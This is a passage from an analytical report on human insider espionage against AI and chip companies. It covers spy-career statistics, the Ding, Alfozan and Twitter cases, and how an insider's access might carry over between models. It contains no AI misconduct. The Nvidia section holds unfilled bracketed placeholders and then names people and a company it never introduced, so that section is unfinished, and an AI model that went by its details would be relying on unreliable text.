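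Herbig's 2008 report also charts how many known spies were active each year. The number peaked at 41 in 1985, then fell to 11 in 2005 and one in 2007. Herbig suggested that the government might be prosecuting fewer cases in public or catching spies more effectively, but warned that other spies might still be at work. Her 2017 list includes twelve people who had begun spying by the middle of 2007 and were arrested later.

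Among people who began spying in 1990 or later, the share who lasted five years or more is low, but it may still rise. It was 19 per cent (7 of 37) in the 2008 edition and had not risen by the 2017 edition, when it was 18 per cent (12 of 67). But the later edition added many people whom the authorities had caught quickly, and six of the 67 began in 2011 or later, too late to reach five years before the list closed.

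In a more recent case, the FBI arrested Manuel Rocha, a former American ambassador to Bolivia, in December 2023. He pleaded guilty in April 2024 to acting as an agent of Cuba. Prosecutors traced his work for Cuba back to at least 1981, the year he joined the State Department. He therefore lasted more than 40 years before his arrest, longer than anyone on Herbig's list. He was a serving diplomat for about half of that time, until he left the State Department in 2002. He belongs with the people who began in the 1980s, but the FBI did not arrest him until more than 30 years after that decade ended.

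Other spies are missing from the public lists because governments keep their cases quiet. Herbig and Wiskoff note that classified records contain more cases than the public ones. Until the late 1970s, officials often chose not to prosecute a spy if a trial would reveal secrets. Nobody outside government can tell whether those spies lasted longer than the ones in the lists.

### How the same spies can give different answers

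A made-up example shows how much the answer depends on who is counted. Suppose ten people first try to spy in the same year. The authorities stop three at the first attempt. The other seven supply secrets for 1, 2, 4, 8, 15, 20 and 25 years before they are arrested.

| Who is in the count | Years of spying | Median |
|---|---|---|
| All ten | 0, 0, 0, 1, 2, 4, 8, 15, 20, 25 | 3 years |
| Only those who passed something on | 1, 2, 4, 8, 15, 20, 25 | 8 years |
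| Only those arrested in the first ten years | 0, 0, 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 | 1 year |
| Only the three who became famous | 15, 20, 25 | 20 years |

The right answer to how long a working source keeps supplying secrets is eight years. A researcher who looked at these spies after ten years would find a median career of one year, because the three longest careers would still be secret. A reader who knew them only from books would think spies last for decades, because people write books about the most damaging cases.

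Wrong dates would also change the results. If the person who spied for two years had then stopped and been arrested 20 years later, counting from start to arrest would give 22 years. If investigators could prove only the last three years of the eight-year career, the court record would show only those three.

### What the figures can support

The figures are good evidence that long careers are a regular part of espionage. In both lists, about one known spy in six lasted ten years or more, by one measure or the other. In Herbig's list, 117 of the 209 people lasted at least a year, which is longer than some AI companies keep the same leading model. The figures also support the claim that many attempts fail at once, especially when an inexperienced volunteer looks for a buyer.

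These cases are a much weaker guide to how long a spy would last at an AI company. Most of these people worked for the government or the armed forces, and all of them were American citizens, whereas AI companies also employ many people from other countries. Some spies at private companies have also lasted for decades. Dongfan Chung, an engineer at Rockwell and later Boeing, began to supply China in 1979, by Herbig's dates, and the FBI arrested him in 2008. Chi Mak, an engineer at a Navy contractor, began in 1983 and lasted until 2005. But two defence engineers are too few to show whether companies usually catch spies faster or more slowly than government agencies do.

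The figures also do not give a discovery rate, which is the number of spies found in a year divided by the number active that year. The lists give a rough count of the spies found, but nobody knows how many were active, because that number includes spies who were never caught.

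## What have employees taken from AI and chip companies, and over how long?

The lists of known American spies include few people from private companies. Court records of trade-secret thefts partly make up for this, and the most detailed are about Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google. Ding copied documents about Google's AI computers for almost a year, then kept his job for another eight months. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted him on seven counts of theft of trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which means stealing secrets to benefit a foreign government. The judge later threw out the espionage counts.

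### What Ding copied

Ding was born in China, took a master's degree in California and worked at two American chip-design companies before joining Google in May 2019. He wrote software that helped graphics chips (GPUs), the processors most companies use for AI, run efficiently in Google's data centres. According to the Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), his job gave him permission to read confidential material about the data centres' hardware and software and the AI models they supported.

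On 21 May 2022, Ding uploaded 129 files of notes and screenshots from his work laptop to a personal cloud account. He uploaded more in June and July. The Wire China, an online business magazine, reported in its account of the trial that he had by then uploaded nearly 600 documents, 55 of which prosecutors counted as trade secrets. The uploads continued at intervals until 2 May 2023. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* gives the government's total as 1,255 documents with about 14,000 pages. Prosecutors said that 105 of the documents contained trade secrets, so by their counts Ding had uploaded more than half of those within about ten weeks.

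The indictment sorts the secrets into seven categories. Google designs its own AI chip, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), and three categories cover the chip's internal workings, the machines built around it, and the software that runs it. Two cover Google's GPU machines and their software. The last two cover a custom network card that moves data quickly between machines. A leading AI model is too large for a single chip, so thousands of chips must work together as one computer. Much of what Ding copied explained how Google makes them do this.

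None of the seven categories contained model weights. Like algorithmic insights, the files were know-how, but they described the computers that train a model more than the model itself. They could help with later models too, but perhaps only at a company whose computers were similar to Google's. Technical staff at one Chinese employer that considered hiring Ding had a similar concern. They told a recruiter that Google had built most of its systems itself and that people used to them might not adapt well elsewhere.

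A defence expert testified that it was very implausible that anyone could rebuild Google's system, or even parts of it, from the 105 documents. The jury still convicted Ding of theft in all seven categories.

### The two Chinese companies

Ding had been looking for a job in China since at least August 2020, when he began writing to a Chinese recruiter. From 2021 to early 2022 the recruiter put him in touch with six companies, without success. Then the recruiter introduced him to the chairman of Beijing Rongshu Lianzhi Technology, a start-up working on data security and encryption. They spoke by video in May 2022, the month of the first upload. In June Rongshu offered him the post of chief technology officer at 100,000 yuan a month, about $14,800 at the time.

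Ding accepted and did not tell Google. That August the chairman asked him about an internal Google library and whether he could explain it to Rongshu's engineers. Ding replied that it would be better to discuss it once he was back in China. Asked about confidentiality, he wrote that it covered the documents but not a person's knowledge after leaving the job. Even if the law does protect that knowledge, a company has no way to remove it from a departing engineer's memory.

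Ding spent almost five months in China from the end of October 2022, while still employed by Google. ChatGPT came out during his stay, and the two men decided to build a supercomputer for training large language models. They pitched the idea to several well-known investors in April 2023, and all of them declined. One said many technical points were still missing. Ding resigned from Rongshu later that month, and his main series of uploads ended a few days later.

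By the end of May he was acting as chief executive of his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, which planned to build software for managing large groups of AI chips. MiraclePlus, a Chinese programme that invests in young companies, accepted his application and in November 2023 agreed to take 7 per cent of Zhisuan. At MiraclePlus's investor day in Beijing, he appeared on stage in front of a slide claiming that he was one of fewer than ten people in the world who could build a computing platform of tens of thousands of chips. A document he sent round the company that week said Zhisuan only needed to "replicate and upgrade" Google's platform and then adapt it to Chinese conditions.

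But prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding had sent the files to anyone, or even that he had opened them after uploading them. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026) reported that his lawyer, Grant Fondo, told the jury that "he apparently intended to do stuff that he never actually did". So in the best-documented theft from an AI company, an employee stored secrets and planned to profit from them, but there is no proof that he delivered them to anyone.

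### How Google found out

Google at first noticed only a small part of the copying. On about 2 December 2023, while in China again, Ding uploaded 66 more files to a second personal account. Some contained information about Google employees, and the security team suspected he might be planning to leave and take colleagues with him. When an investigator called him on 8 December, Ding said he wanted a record of his own work and had no other job. He signed a statement that he had deleted all the Google material he held, and the investigator closed the case.

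At that point Google still did not know about the earlier uploads or the two companies. Ding booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January 2024 and resigned on 26 December. A few days later someone outside Google told Google about his appearance at the investor day. Google has not publicly named the person. Its security team suspended Ding's access within about an hour, searched his past network activity and found the uploads from 2022 and 2023. The FBI searched his home on 6 January, the day before his flight.

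Google's logs had therefore held a record of the uploads for up to 19 months. Google's monitoring had not flagged them, partly because the software did not recognise the copies as company documents, according to testimony from one of its security staff. The Wire China reports that Google's systems also record about three trillion data points on employees' activity each day, and that the software tracking uploads and downloads logs six million events. Searching one person's history took days at most, but somebody first had to suspect that person. The FBI likewise recorded Robert Hanssen's computer searches for years before anyone looked at them.

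On three days in early December, Google's door records also showed Ding entering his office in California while he was in China. The indictment says that Google had an automatic alert for when an employee's badge and login appeared to be in different places, but according to The Wire China the company failed to flag this case. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former US defence intelligence official who tracks Chinese economic espionage, told the magazine that Google's work on insider threats had been "horrific".

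Google probably would not have found the main theft in time without the tip. Ding had already resigned and would have been in Beijing within two weeks. He was caught because he appeared on a stage and told investors about his experience at Google, which someone working quietly for an intelligence service would have had no reason to do.

### Why the espionage convictions fell

An FBI official called the jury's verdict the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges (the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*). To prove economic espionage, prosecutors had to show that Ding stole the secrets intending or knowing that the theft would benefit a foreign government or a body it controls.

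They had a good deal of evidence about his dealings with the Chinese state. In the autumn of 2023 he discussed an investment with a state-owned company in Shanghai, visited a government-backed technology zone in Chongqing, and listed a state-owned supercomputer maker among Zhisuan's possible customers. In December he applied to a government talent programme and wrote that his work would help China match the international level in computing infrastructure.

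The theft charges covered uploads up to April 2023, but most of this evidence came from September or later. At a hearing in June 2026, Judge Vince Chhabria said it was "very hard for me to conclude that he had that intent in April". Prosecutors argued that a jury could find that Ding had planned to work with the Chinese state from as early as May 2022. He had also downloaded the stolen files from the cloud to his own laptop in December 2023, which they called part of the same continuing crime. The judge replied that the theft was complete by April 2023 and that the government had never presented the download to the jury as a separate theft.

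In his 29 June order refusing Ding a new trial, however, Chhabria wrote that there was "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan (MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026)). On 20 August he acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts and upheld the seven theft counts (Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026)). He described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*). Two defence lawyers, Adams and Brown (2026), concluded from the case in *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage* that a defendant's ineptitude can weaken proof that he was working for a foreign government.

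On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. The maximum was ten years for each theft count. He must also pay Google nearly $190,000. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, reports a fine of $2,500, while Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) reports $25,000.

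The Justice Department is appealing the acquittal (Associated Press, in ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer*, 2026), and Ding is appealing his conviction (MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). In October the US State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three companies linked to MiraclePlus. China's commerce ministry objected and said the country's progress in AI had nothing to do with stolen secrets.

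So far, it has been proven that Ding stole from the AI company he worked for and meant to start a business in China, but not that a government obtained AI secrets through him.

### Three other convictions

Three more engineers convicted in US courts are a useful comparison, although none stole AI models and only two worked on chips for their employers.

**Anthony Levandowski** helped lead Google's self-driving car project, which later became Waymo. He resigned in January 2016 to start a self-driving lorry company, which Uber bought later that year. Waymo said he had downloaded about 14,000 files the month before he left. Prosecutors argued that he took a trade secret when he left and, according to the Justice Department, the judge called it the biggest trade-secret crime he had ever seen. Levandowski was sentenced to 18 months in prison, but President Trump pardoned him in January 2021 before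 he had served any of it.

**Chenguang Gong** designed chips for infrared sensors at a research company near Los Angeles. He began copying files in March 2023, about two months after he started work there, and the company dismissed him in April. He took more than 3,600 files, including some on technology for detecting missile launches, and copied about half of them after accepting a job with a competitor. He pleaded guilty, and a judge sentenced him to 46 months in prison (Justice Department).

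**Hao Zhang** worked for Skyworks, an American maker of radio chips for phones, and his associate Wei Pang worked for its rival Avago. They shared their employers' secrets with each other and with partners in China, then moved there in 2009 to make similar chips with the support of Tianjin University, a state institution. Zhang also took out patents in his own name that used secrets he knew had come from Avago. The Justice Department reported that a judge convicted him, without a jury, of both economic espionage and theft. The link with a state body was central to this case, whereas the charges against Ding included no such link.

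| Person | Time employed | Time spent copying | Recipient | What was taken | How found | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding | Google, May 2019 to January 2024 | May 2022 to May 2023, and December 2023 | None proven; he was building his own company | Designs and software for AI chips and supercomputers | Tip from outside, then a search of old logs | Seven theft convictions; one year less a day; both sides appealing |
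| Levandowski | Google, 2007 to January 2016 | Mainly his last weeks | His own start-up, later part of Uber | Files on self-driving cars | Waymo examined his old laptop after he left | Guilty plea; 18 months; pardoned |
| Gong | Sensor company, January to April 2023 | About four weeks | None proven; he had accepted a competitor's offer | Sensor designs for military use | Investigators found the files on drives at his home | Guilty plea; 46 months |
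| Zhang | Skyworks, until 2009 | While employed; exact dates unclear | Business partners and a university-backed company in China | Designs for radio chips in phones | Avago's secrets turned up in patent applications | Convictions for espionage and theft; 18 months |

### Did anyone supply one product after another?

None of the four is known to have delivered the secrets of one product generation and then stayed to deliver those of the next. Levandowski and Gong each collected one set of files shortly before leaving. Zhang and Pang came closer to a continuing supply because they passed on secrets while still employed, but the secrets concerned one kind of chip, and both men soon left to make it themselves.

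Ding's case is harder to classify. He copied files for nearly a year, so the later ones may have described newer designs than the earlier ones. The charges don't show whether they did, because they give almost the same dates, from the start of June 2022 to 17 April 2023, for all seven categories. But he collected most of the important documents in the first few months, and then apparently stopped for seven months while he was still at Google, when someone whose buyer wanted regular updates would have had a reason to continue.

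Ding's case does show that an employee could have had time to take more than one new model. Google took 19 months to discover his first uploads, and in that time it announced two new leading models, PaLM 2 in May 2023 and Gemini in December. An insider who went unnoticed for as long and had access to the weights of both might have taken both. Nothing in the case suggests that Ding could have done so. The indictment says that Google gave access to the secrets he took only to employees who needed them for their work, and when he tried to open internal documents two days after resigning, the system blocked his access to some of them.

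The engineers' motive explains much of this pattern. They wanted to use what they knew at a new company, which meant leaving the old one, so their last months were the natural time to copy and they had little reason to stay afterwards. A spy whose buyer pays for each delivery has a reason to stay, as Ames and Walker did, because resigning ends the income.

A case from another industry shows that a private employee can have that second kind of arrangement. Peter Williams ran a unit of the American defence contractor L3Harris that made hacking tools for the US government and its allies. In October 2025 he pleaded guilty to stealing at least eight components of these tools over about three years and selling them to a Russian broker, which had promised him further payments for support. In February 2026 the US government imposed sanctions on the Russian company Operation Zero and its owner over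 the theft (King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026)). Williams stayed in his job while he kept selling new tools, each of which the buyer could use at once, like the weights of a new model.

### The thieves who do not appear in court

Four convictions are too few to support a general rule. Even if a third of all convicted thieves had supplied successive products, a random sample of four would include none of them about one time in five ((2/3)^4 ≈ 0.20).

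Court records are also a biased sample, because thieves who leave are easier to catch. The old employer may examine their laptop, as Waymo did, and a new company has to show investors or customers what it can make. Zhang's patents and Ding's presentation were both public. An insider who stays and passes secrets to a government gives the employer no resignation to investigate and no rival product to recognise. Court records would therefore contain mostly people who copied and left, even if spies who stayed were fairly common.

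Many thefts that companies do discover probably never reach a court either. Google closed its first inquiry into Ding after he signed a promise. If nobody had reported his presentation, the only record might have been an internal note about 66 files. Prosecutors also choose cases they can prove, and it is easier to prove that a suspect copied thousands of documents than that they memorised a few good ideas, as Ana Montes memorised what she read.

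## Have foreign states reached people inside AI companies?

No public case has established that a foreign state had a source inside a company that builds leading AI models. The closest case began in October 2026, when the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer at OpenAI. Prosecutors accuse him of hiding a recorder in a room where OpenAI executives met. He has pleaded not guilty, and the accusation has not been proved.

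### The recorder in the conference room

OpenAI hired Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi national, in July 2025. According to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), staff found a recording device behind a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco on about 30 September 2026, and OpenAI worked out that it had been there for about two days. Meetings in the room often covered unpublished research, product plans, technical progress and dealings with governments. Alfozan was not authorised to use the room or join those meetings.

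The room had no camera when the device was placed there, so the complaint relies on other evidence that he placed it. *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device* (Tucker, 2026) reports that cameras elsewhere in the office showed him near the room nearly a dozen times in September. After finding the device, OpenAI added a camera, which filmed him entering the room and checking behind the television. Staff also opened a bag he had left in a different room and found his wallet, identification and a similar recorder. OpenAI said it had evidence that he planned to put more devices around the building.

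OpenAI reported the matter to the FBI, which arrested him on 9 October. The company dismissed him and said it had no indication so far that he had improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data. The statement doesn't cover what he was allowed to read for his job, such as material in OpenAI's shared code store. It also came only two weeks after the discovery, and an early search that finds little is weak evidence. Google closed its first inquiry into Linwei Ding without noticing his earlier uploads.

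Prosecutors have since alleged that his personal computer held hundreds of audio files, according to Slashdot's *Saudi National Charged In OpenAI Bugging To Be Released* (2026), which quotes CNBC. Dozens were allegedly recordings of meetings or conversations at OpenAI "throughout September 2026", and many included discussions of what prosecutors said might be trade secrets. Prosecutors also say that he uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential ones (Moon (2026), in *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*). Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026) reports that prosecutors found AI-generated transcripts of some recordings, sorted by date and content, and believe he had not attended many of the meetings.

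If these claims are true, the employee would have been recording for most of September, even though OpenAI found one device within two days. He would also have obtained secrets well outside his own work. Need-to-know access does not protect what executives say aloud in a room with a recorder in it. A working recorder there might have picked up plans for the next model as well as the current one.

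### The alleged Saudi connection

Most of what prosecutors have said about Saudi Arabia comes from arguments over bail, where they had to show that Alfozan might flee, not that he was a spy.

In October, prosecutors told the court that Alfozan had been in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, who had tried several times to recruit him for an AI initiative in Saudi Arabia, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026). Focal News describes a WhatsApp exchange from May 2026 in which the royal told him that Saudi Arabia needed him more than the United States did. Alfozan allegedly replied "100", apparently meaning he fully agreed. Prosecutors say he was also in touch with representatives of the Saudi communications ministry.

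His travel plans added to their concern. The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* reports prosecutors' claim that he planned to fly to Riyadh with his wife and baby son on 12 October, on one-way tickets. The FBI arrested him three days before the flight, and his wife and son left without him. 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Wall Street Journal report, adds that the Saudi government allegedly paid for their original tickets. After that flight was cancelled, a member of the Saudi military booked them another. Alfozan's lawyers replied that this person was married to his wife's sister, and that his wife had left because of a visa problem and planned to return to support him.

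The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles also offered to pay Alfozan's entire bail. Magistrate Judge Alex Tse asked whether the offer would still hold if bail were $10 million and said it seemed "like a blank check". On 19 October, Tse ordered Alfozan held as a flight risk.

None of this shows that anyone asked Alfozan to record meetings. Governments help citizens who are in trouble abroad, and a Saudi official trying to build an AI industry has an obvious reason to court a Saudi engineer at OpenAI. The reported messages are an invitation to leave the company, while an intelligence service that wanted a lasting source there would normally want him to stay. But a job at home could also be a reward for bringing secrets with him.

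The timing helps prosecutors more than it did in Ding's case, because Alfozan's alleged exchange with the royal came about four months before the September recordings. But earlier contact with an official does not show that anyone instructed him to spy.

Prosecutors wrote in their October filing that he might have wanted to improve his own business prospects, to help a foreign government, or both. The business motive is plausible. Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), which summarises CNBC's reporting, reports that he was also a partner in a Saudi venture capital firm, and investors could profit from knowing OpenAI's plans without any spy service involved.

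The filings do not establish who, if anyone, directed him. If the allegations are true, he may have been a recruited insider, a would-be volunteer or someone acting only for himself. He may also have an innocent explanation he has not yet given in court.

### One charge, and release on bond

Alfozan faces one count of intercepting oral communications, which carries a maximum sentence of five years. Prosecutors have not charged him with espionage, theft of trade secrets or acting as a foreign agent. But senior officials have called the case a matter of national security, and prosecutors said in October that "additional serious charges" might follow.

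Alfozan's lawyer, David Rizk, wrote in a November motion for release that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that his client was stealing trade secrets or acting as an unregistered Saudi agent. Prosecutors answered that the motion wrongly presumed their investigation was complete.

On 24 November, Tse agreed to release Alfozan on a $1 million bond. Alfozan was to pay half, and three long-standing friends guaranteed the rest, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026). He has to wear an ankle monitor and stay in northern California. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," Tse said. Tse was deciding whether the evidence justified keeping Alfozan in jail before trial, so neither his remark nor the October order settles whether Alfozan was a spy.

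The next day prosecutors asked the court to revoke the release, arguing that his ties to Saudi Arabia still gave him a reason to leave. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026) reported that a hearing was due on 3 December. The trial is set for 20 January 2027 before Vince Chhabria, the judge who threw out Ding's espionage convictions (Constantin, *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*, 2026).

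Unless prosecutors add charges, even a guilty verdict would leave it uncertain whether any foreign government was involved. A jury can convict someone of secretly recording a conversation without deciding what he wanted the recording for.

### The Twitter employees who worked for Saudi Arabia

The evidence of a state's involvement was stronger in an earlier case. In 2014 and 2015, Saudi officials recruited employees of Twitter, now called X, to find out who ran accounts that criticised the kingdom. The case has no bearing on Alfozan's guilt, but it is the clearest example of a foreign government obtaining secrets through staff at a San Francisco technology company.

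Ahmad Abouammo managed Twitter's partnerships with prominent users in the Middle East. In London in December 2014, he met Bader al-Asaker, a senior aide to Mohammed bin Salman, now the Saudi crown prince. Al-Asaker gave him a luxury watch. Abouammo soon began looking up private details of a well-known anonymous critic's account. Al-Asaker later sent money to a Lebanese bank account in the name of one of Abouammo's relatives. Abouammo left Twitter in May 2015.

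Prosecutors say a second employee took over the work that month. Ali Alzabarah, a Saudi engineer who helped keep the site running, met al-Asaker near Washington. Within about a week Alzabarah was looking up users' private data, which his job did not require. By November he had looked at more than 6,000 accounts. Western intelligence officials reportedly warned Twitter about him. His managers confronted him on 2 December and sent him home. He flew to Saudi Arabia with his family the next day, and no court has tried him.

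A jury convicted Abouammo in August 2022 of acting as an unregistered Saudi agent, among other crimes. A judge sentenced him to three and a half years in prison. In 2024 an appeals court upheld his conviction as a foreign agent but sent the case back for a new sentence.

The two Twitter employees each supplied information for roughly half a year, and together they gave Saudi Arabia access for about a year. The handover from one to the other resembles the one from John Walker to Jerry Whitworth. Both men already worked at Twitter when al-Asaker met them, so screening them as applicants would probably have found nothing.

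Prosecutors could link Abouammo to a government because they had evidence of a meeting, a gift and payments, and of searches at the same time or afterwards that served Saudi interests. In Alfozan's case, they have described contacts with officials and recordings of meetings, but have not publicly shown that anyone paid for the recordings or received them.

The comparison with AI secrets has limits. An employee can send a user's email address or telephone number in a message, whereas model weights are enormous and AI companies have more reason to guard them. But the Saudi officials always had more critics to identify, and they found employees who could keep supplying the information. A government that wanted information about each new AI model would also need a continuing source.

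The ending also shows the danger of confronting a suspected spy too soon. Within a day of confronting Alzabarah, Twitter had lost its chance to see him in court. OpenAI instead installed a camera and went to the FBI, which arrested Alfozan nine days after staff found the recorder.

### Reaching a leader without getting a job

A state may not need to recruit an employee if it can reach someone the employee trusts. This possibility came up in November 2026 in a scandal at Nvidia, which designs the chips many AI companies use to train their models.

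[Nvidia executive, name to be confirmed] reportedly lost his position after admitting to an affair with an executive at [Singapore-based data-centre company, name to be confirmed]. US officials reportedly believe that China's Ministry of State Security, its main civilian intelligence service, had recruited her. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) also cites reports that surveillance had revealed her passing information to Beijing.

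China has denied any espionage. Nvidia's board opened an investigation and does not think the affair compromised company secrets or national security. No court has tested the officials' suspicions, and Huang's admission of an affair does not show that he gave away secrets.

The woman had no job at Nvidia, so she does not fit the definition of an insider. But the head of a technology company knows about products long before they are announced, and someone close to that person could keep learning about new ones for as long as the relationship lasted. Vetting job applicants would not prevent this, and need-to-know rules help least with a leader, who needs to know almost everything.

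A confidant could learn about plans, problems and perhaps a valuable technical idea through conversation, but would still have trouble obtaining model weights, because nobody can convey a terabyte file by talking. The lack of any log of private conversations also limits how reassuring the board's view can be, since investigators can search only messages and file-access records.

Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counterintelligence operative, told Fortune that an approach to an executive may start at a conference, through a business introduction or on a dating app, and rarely begins with a request for secrets. By the time security staff raise concerns, he said, the executive may be too emotionally involved to listen. His warning applies even if the suspicions about Megaspeed turn out to be wrong. AI companies have been hiring counterintelligence staff, but they may find it harder to challenge the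 chief executive than to challenge a junior engineer.

### Intent, success and long service

There is fairly strong evidence that foreign states intend to recruit insiders at technology companies in general. The Twitter case established that a government had sought out an employee and paid for private data. The public evidence is thinner for AI developers. Ding approached Chinese state bodies himself, and the royal who allegedly courted Alfozan was offering him work in Saudi Arabia. States have obvious reasons to want AI secrets, but nobody has proved in court that one recruited an AI developer's employee to steal them.

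There is less evidence that such efforts have succeeded. No public case shows an AI developer's employee passing model weights or source code to a foreign government. If prosecutors are right about Alfozan's recordings, he obtained conversations that may have contained valuable algorithmic insights, but no one has proved that they reached anyone else.

No long-serving spy at an AI developer has been publicly identified. Alfozan worked at OpenAI for about 15 months, the recordings at the company that prosecutors have described all come from one of those months, and he allegedly had a ticket home. Even on the prosecution's account, he looks more like the engineers who gathered material before leaving than like Ana Montes, who stayed for 16 years.

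The lack of an example is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the leading AI developers have been important targets for only a few years. A spy who began supplying secrets from one of them when ChatGPT came out in November 2022 would have lasted just over four years by December 2026. In Katherine Herbig's list of American spies, 56 of the 155 people who passed something on, or 36 per cent, lasted at least five years. The share who lasted at least four would be somewhat higher, perhaps 40 per cent, so one such spy could easily still be in place. If there had been five, each with an independent 40 per cent chance of staying hidden, the chance that none had been caught would be about 1 per cent (0.4^5 ≈ 0.01).

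On those figures, the public record is evidence against a large group of spies who all started in 2022, but it is weak evidence about whether there is even one spy. The evidence against a large group is also weaker than the calculation suggests, because Herbig's list leaves out spies who were never caught, many people now at AI companies arrived after 2022, and an arrest or a charge can come long after a company learns of a problem. Twitter confronted Alzabarah in December 2015, but US prosecutors did not announce charges until November 2019. If an AI company found a spy in 2025, the public might not hear of it for years.

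## Would an insider's access carry over from one model to the next?

A spy who stays at an AI company still needs access to the next model to supply it. John Walker sold whatever he could reach in each Navy posting, and Aldrich Ames had less to sell once the CIA moved him away from Soviet and Russian cases. An AI company also decides who gets access to what when it begins a new model, often for reasons unrelated to spying.

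### An engineer who works on two models

Suppose Dana, an engineer at an AI company, helped train Model A, the company's current best, and has been passing the model's secrets to a foreign intelligence service. The company is now starting work on Model B. It has ordered new chips for a new data centre and is rewriting much of its training software.

Dana first needs a manager to choose her for the project. The manager wants people who have trained a large model before, and Dana has. The manager chooses her for her skills, and nobody has to ask again whether she can be trusted. Ana Montes kept gaining access at the Defense Intelligence Agency because she was good at her work, and Dana could too.

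Dana's access to Model B's code and documents depends on where her colleagues put them. If they write the code in a repository she can already open, she can read it the same day. She can also read whatever they post in her existing chat channels and shared folders until somebody removes her. If the company sets up a separate repository for Model B, somebody has to add her before she can read it.

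Staff often use a new model before customers do, to test it and to help with their own work. If the company offers Model B through the same internal tool as Model A, Dana's old login will probably work for both. She could then tell her handlers what Model B can do and copy its answers, but she wouldn't have the model itself.

She needs the weights for that, and this is where the company's security level matters most. At the second of RAND's five levels, a company keeps its weights on servers and gives access only to relevant employees, but these can include the whole development team, so Dana would probably get access to Model B's weights with the job. At the third level, even authorised people work with the weights through software designed to stop them from copying the file, so Dana could help train Model B without having a direct way to take its weights.

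An insider's access to the code and to the finished model may carry over to the next model without anyone deciding to renew it. Someone has to decide whether she joins the next model's team, but that decision favours experienced staff. Access to the weights is the easiest for the company to withhold, because most people can do their jobs without a copy.

### Why new computers do not remove a trusted employee

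An outside hacker relies on a flaw in a particular program or a stolen password for a particular system, and may lose access when the company replaces that program or system. Dana has access because the company trusts her, so its administrators create an account for her when the new data centre opens.

Unlike new machines, a fresh access list can end an insider's access. The company could copy Model A's access list and make a few changes, or start with an empty list and add only people who currently need access. A copied list keeps everyone whose task ended months ago, unless somebody remembers to remove them.

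RAND's second level already includes a rule of this kind. The security team tracks who has access to which resources and frequently removes permissions that people no longer need. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues go further at the third level of their scale for protecting algorithmic insights, where administrators get special rights only for a stated task and the rights expire after a set period. With an expiry date, Dana's access would end unless somebody renewed it, so nobody would have to remove it.

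Drawing up a new access list for each model doesn't always remove a spy, though. Suppose 200 people could reach Model A's secrets, one of them is a spy, and the company allows only 50 of them to reach Model B's. The spy would have a one in four chance of keeping access if the company picked the 50 at random, but companies pick the people who know the systems best, and a spy who is one of them would stay on the list. The shorter list would still leave investigators with fewer suspects if Model B's secrets leaked.

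The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* shows how access could continue even under a strict system. It sorts every job at a company into five sensitivity levels, from ordinary corporate access at the lowest to custody of the weights at the highest. The company screens people before giving them access, then rescreens them every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. It also rescreens anyone who moves to a higher-level job or whose behaviour raises a warning in monitoring. Staff re-sign their access agreements at least once a year.

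The draft does not list a new model as a reason for rescreening. If Dana's job stays at the same sensitivity level, she can move from Model A to Model B without a new check. At a company that replaces its best model every six months, a custodian could work on two new models between one screening and the next. The company reviews each job's sensitivity level every year and whenever the job's duties or access change significantly, so a new model might prompt a review, but that review would not ask whether the person in the job should have access. A company could close this gap by making each custodian's access end with the model it was granted for.

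### How long employees stay

Dana also has to stay at the company. Abdulrahman Alfozan had been at OpenAI for about 15 months when the FBI arrested him, and Linwei Ding worked at Google for more than four and a half years. We can't tell from these two cases how long most employees stay, but either period would cover more than one model at a company that releases a new one every six months.

Even with high turnover, many employees would stay through several new models. Suppose the company keeps releasing about two models a year. If a fifth of the staff left each year, about half of a group who joined together would still be there after three years and six models. If a third left each year, half the group would be gone in a little under two years, after three models. Both turnover rates are hypothetical, and a spy would not follow the average, because a foreign service that wants a lasting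 source would encourage that person to turn down offers from other companies.

Turnover among colleagues might even help a spy who stays. When experienced engineers leave, managers depend more on those who remain, and someone who has worked on three models is an obvious choice to lead part of the fourth. A source who leaves could also introduce a replacement, as Walker did with Jerry Whitworth.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list former employees as a separate risk for insights, and note that some may not realise that what they know is secret. The researchers recommend that companies close a departing employee's accounts, recover any devices and remind the person of the confidentiality agreement.

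### Weights can stay in one place

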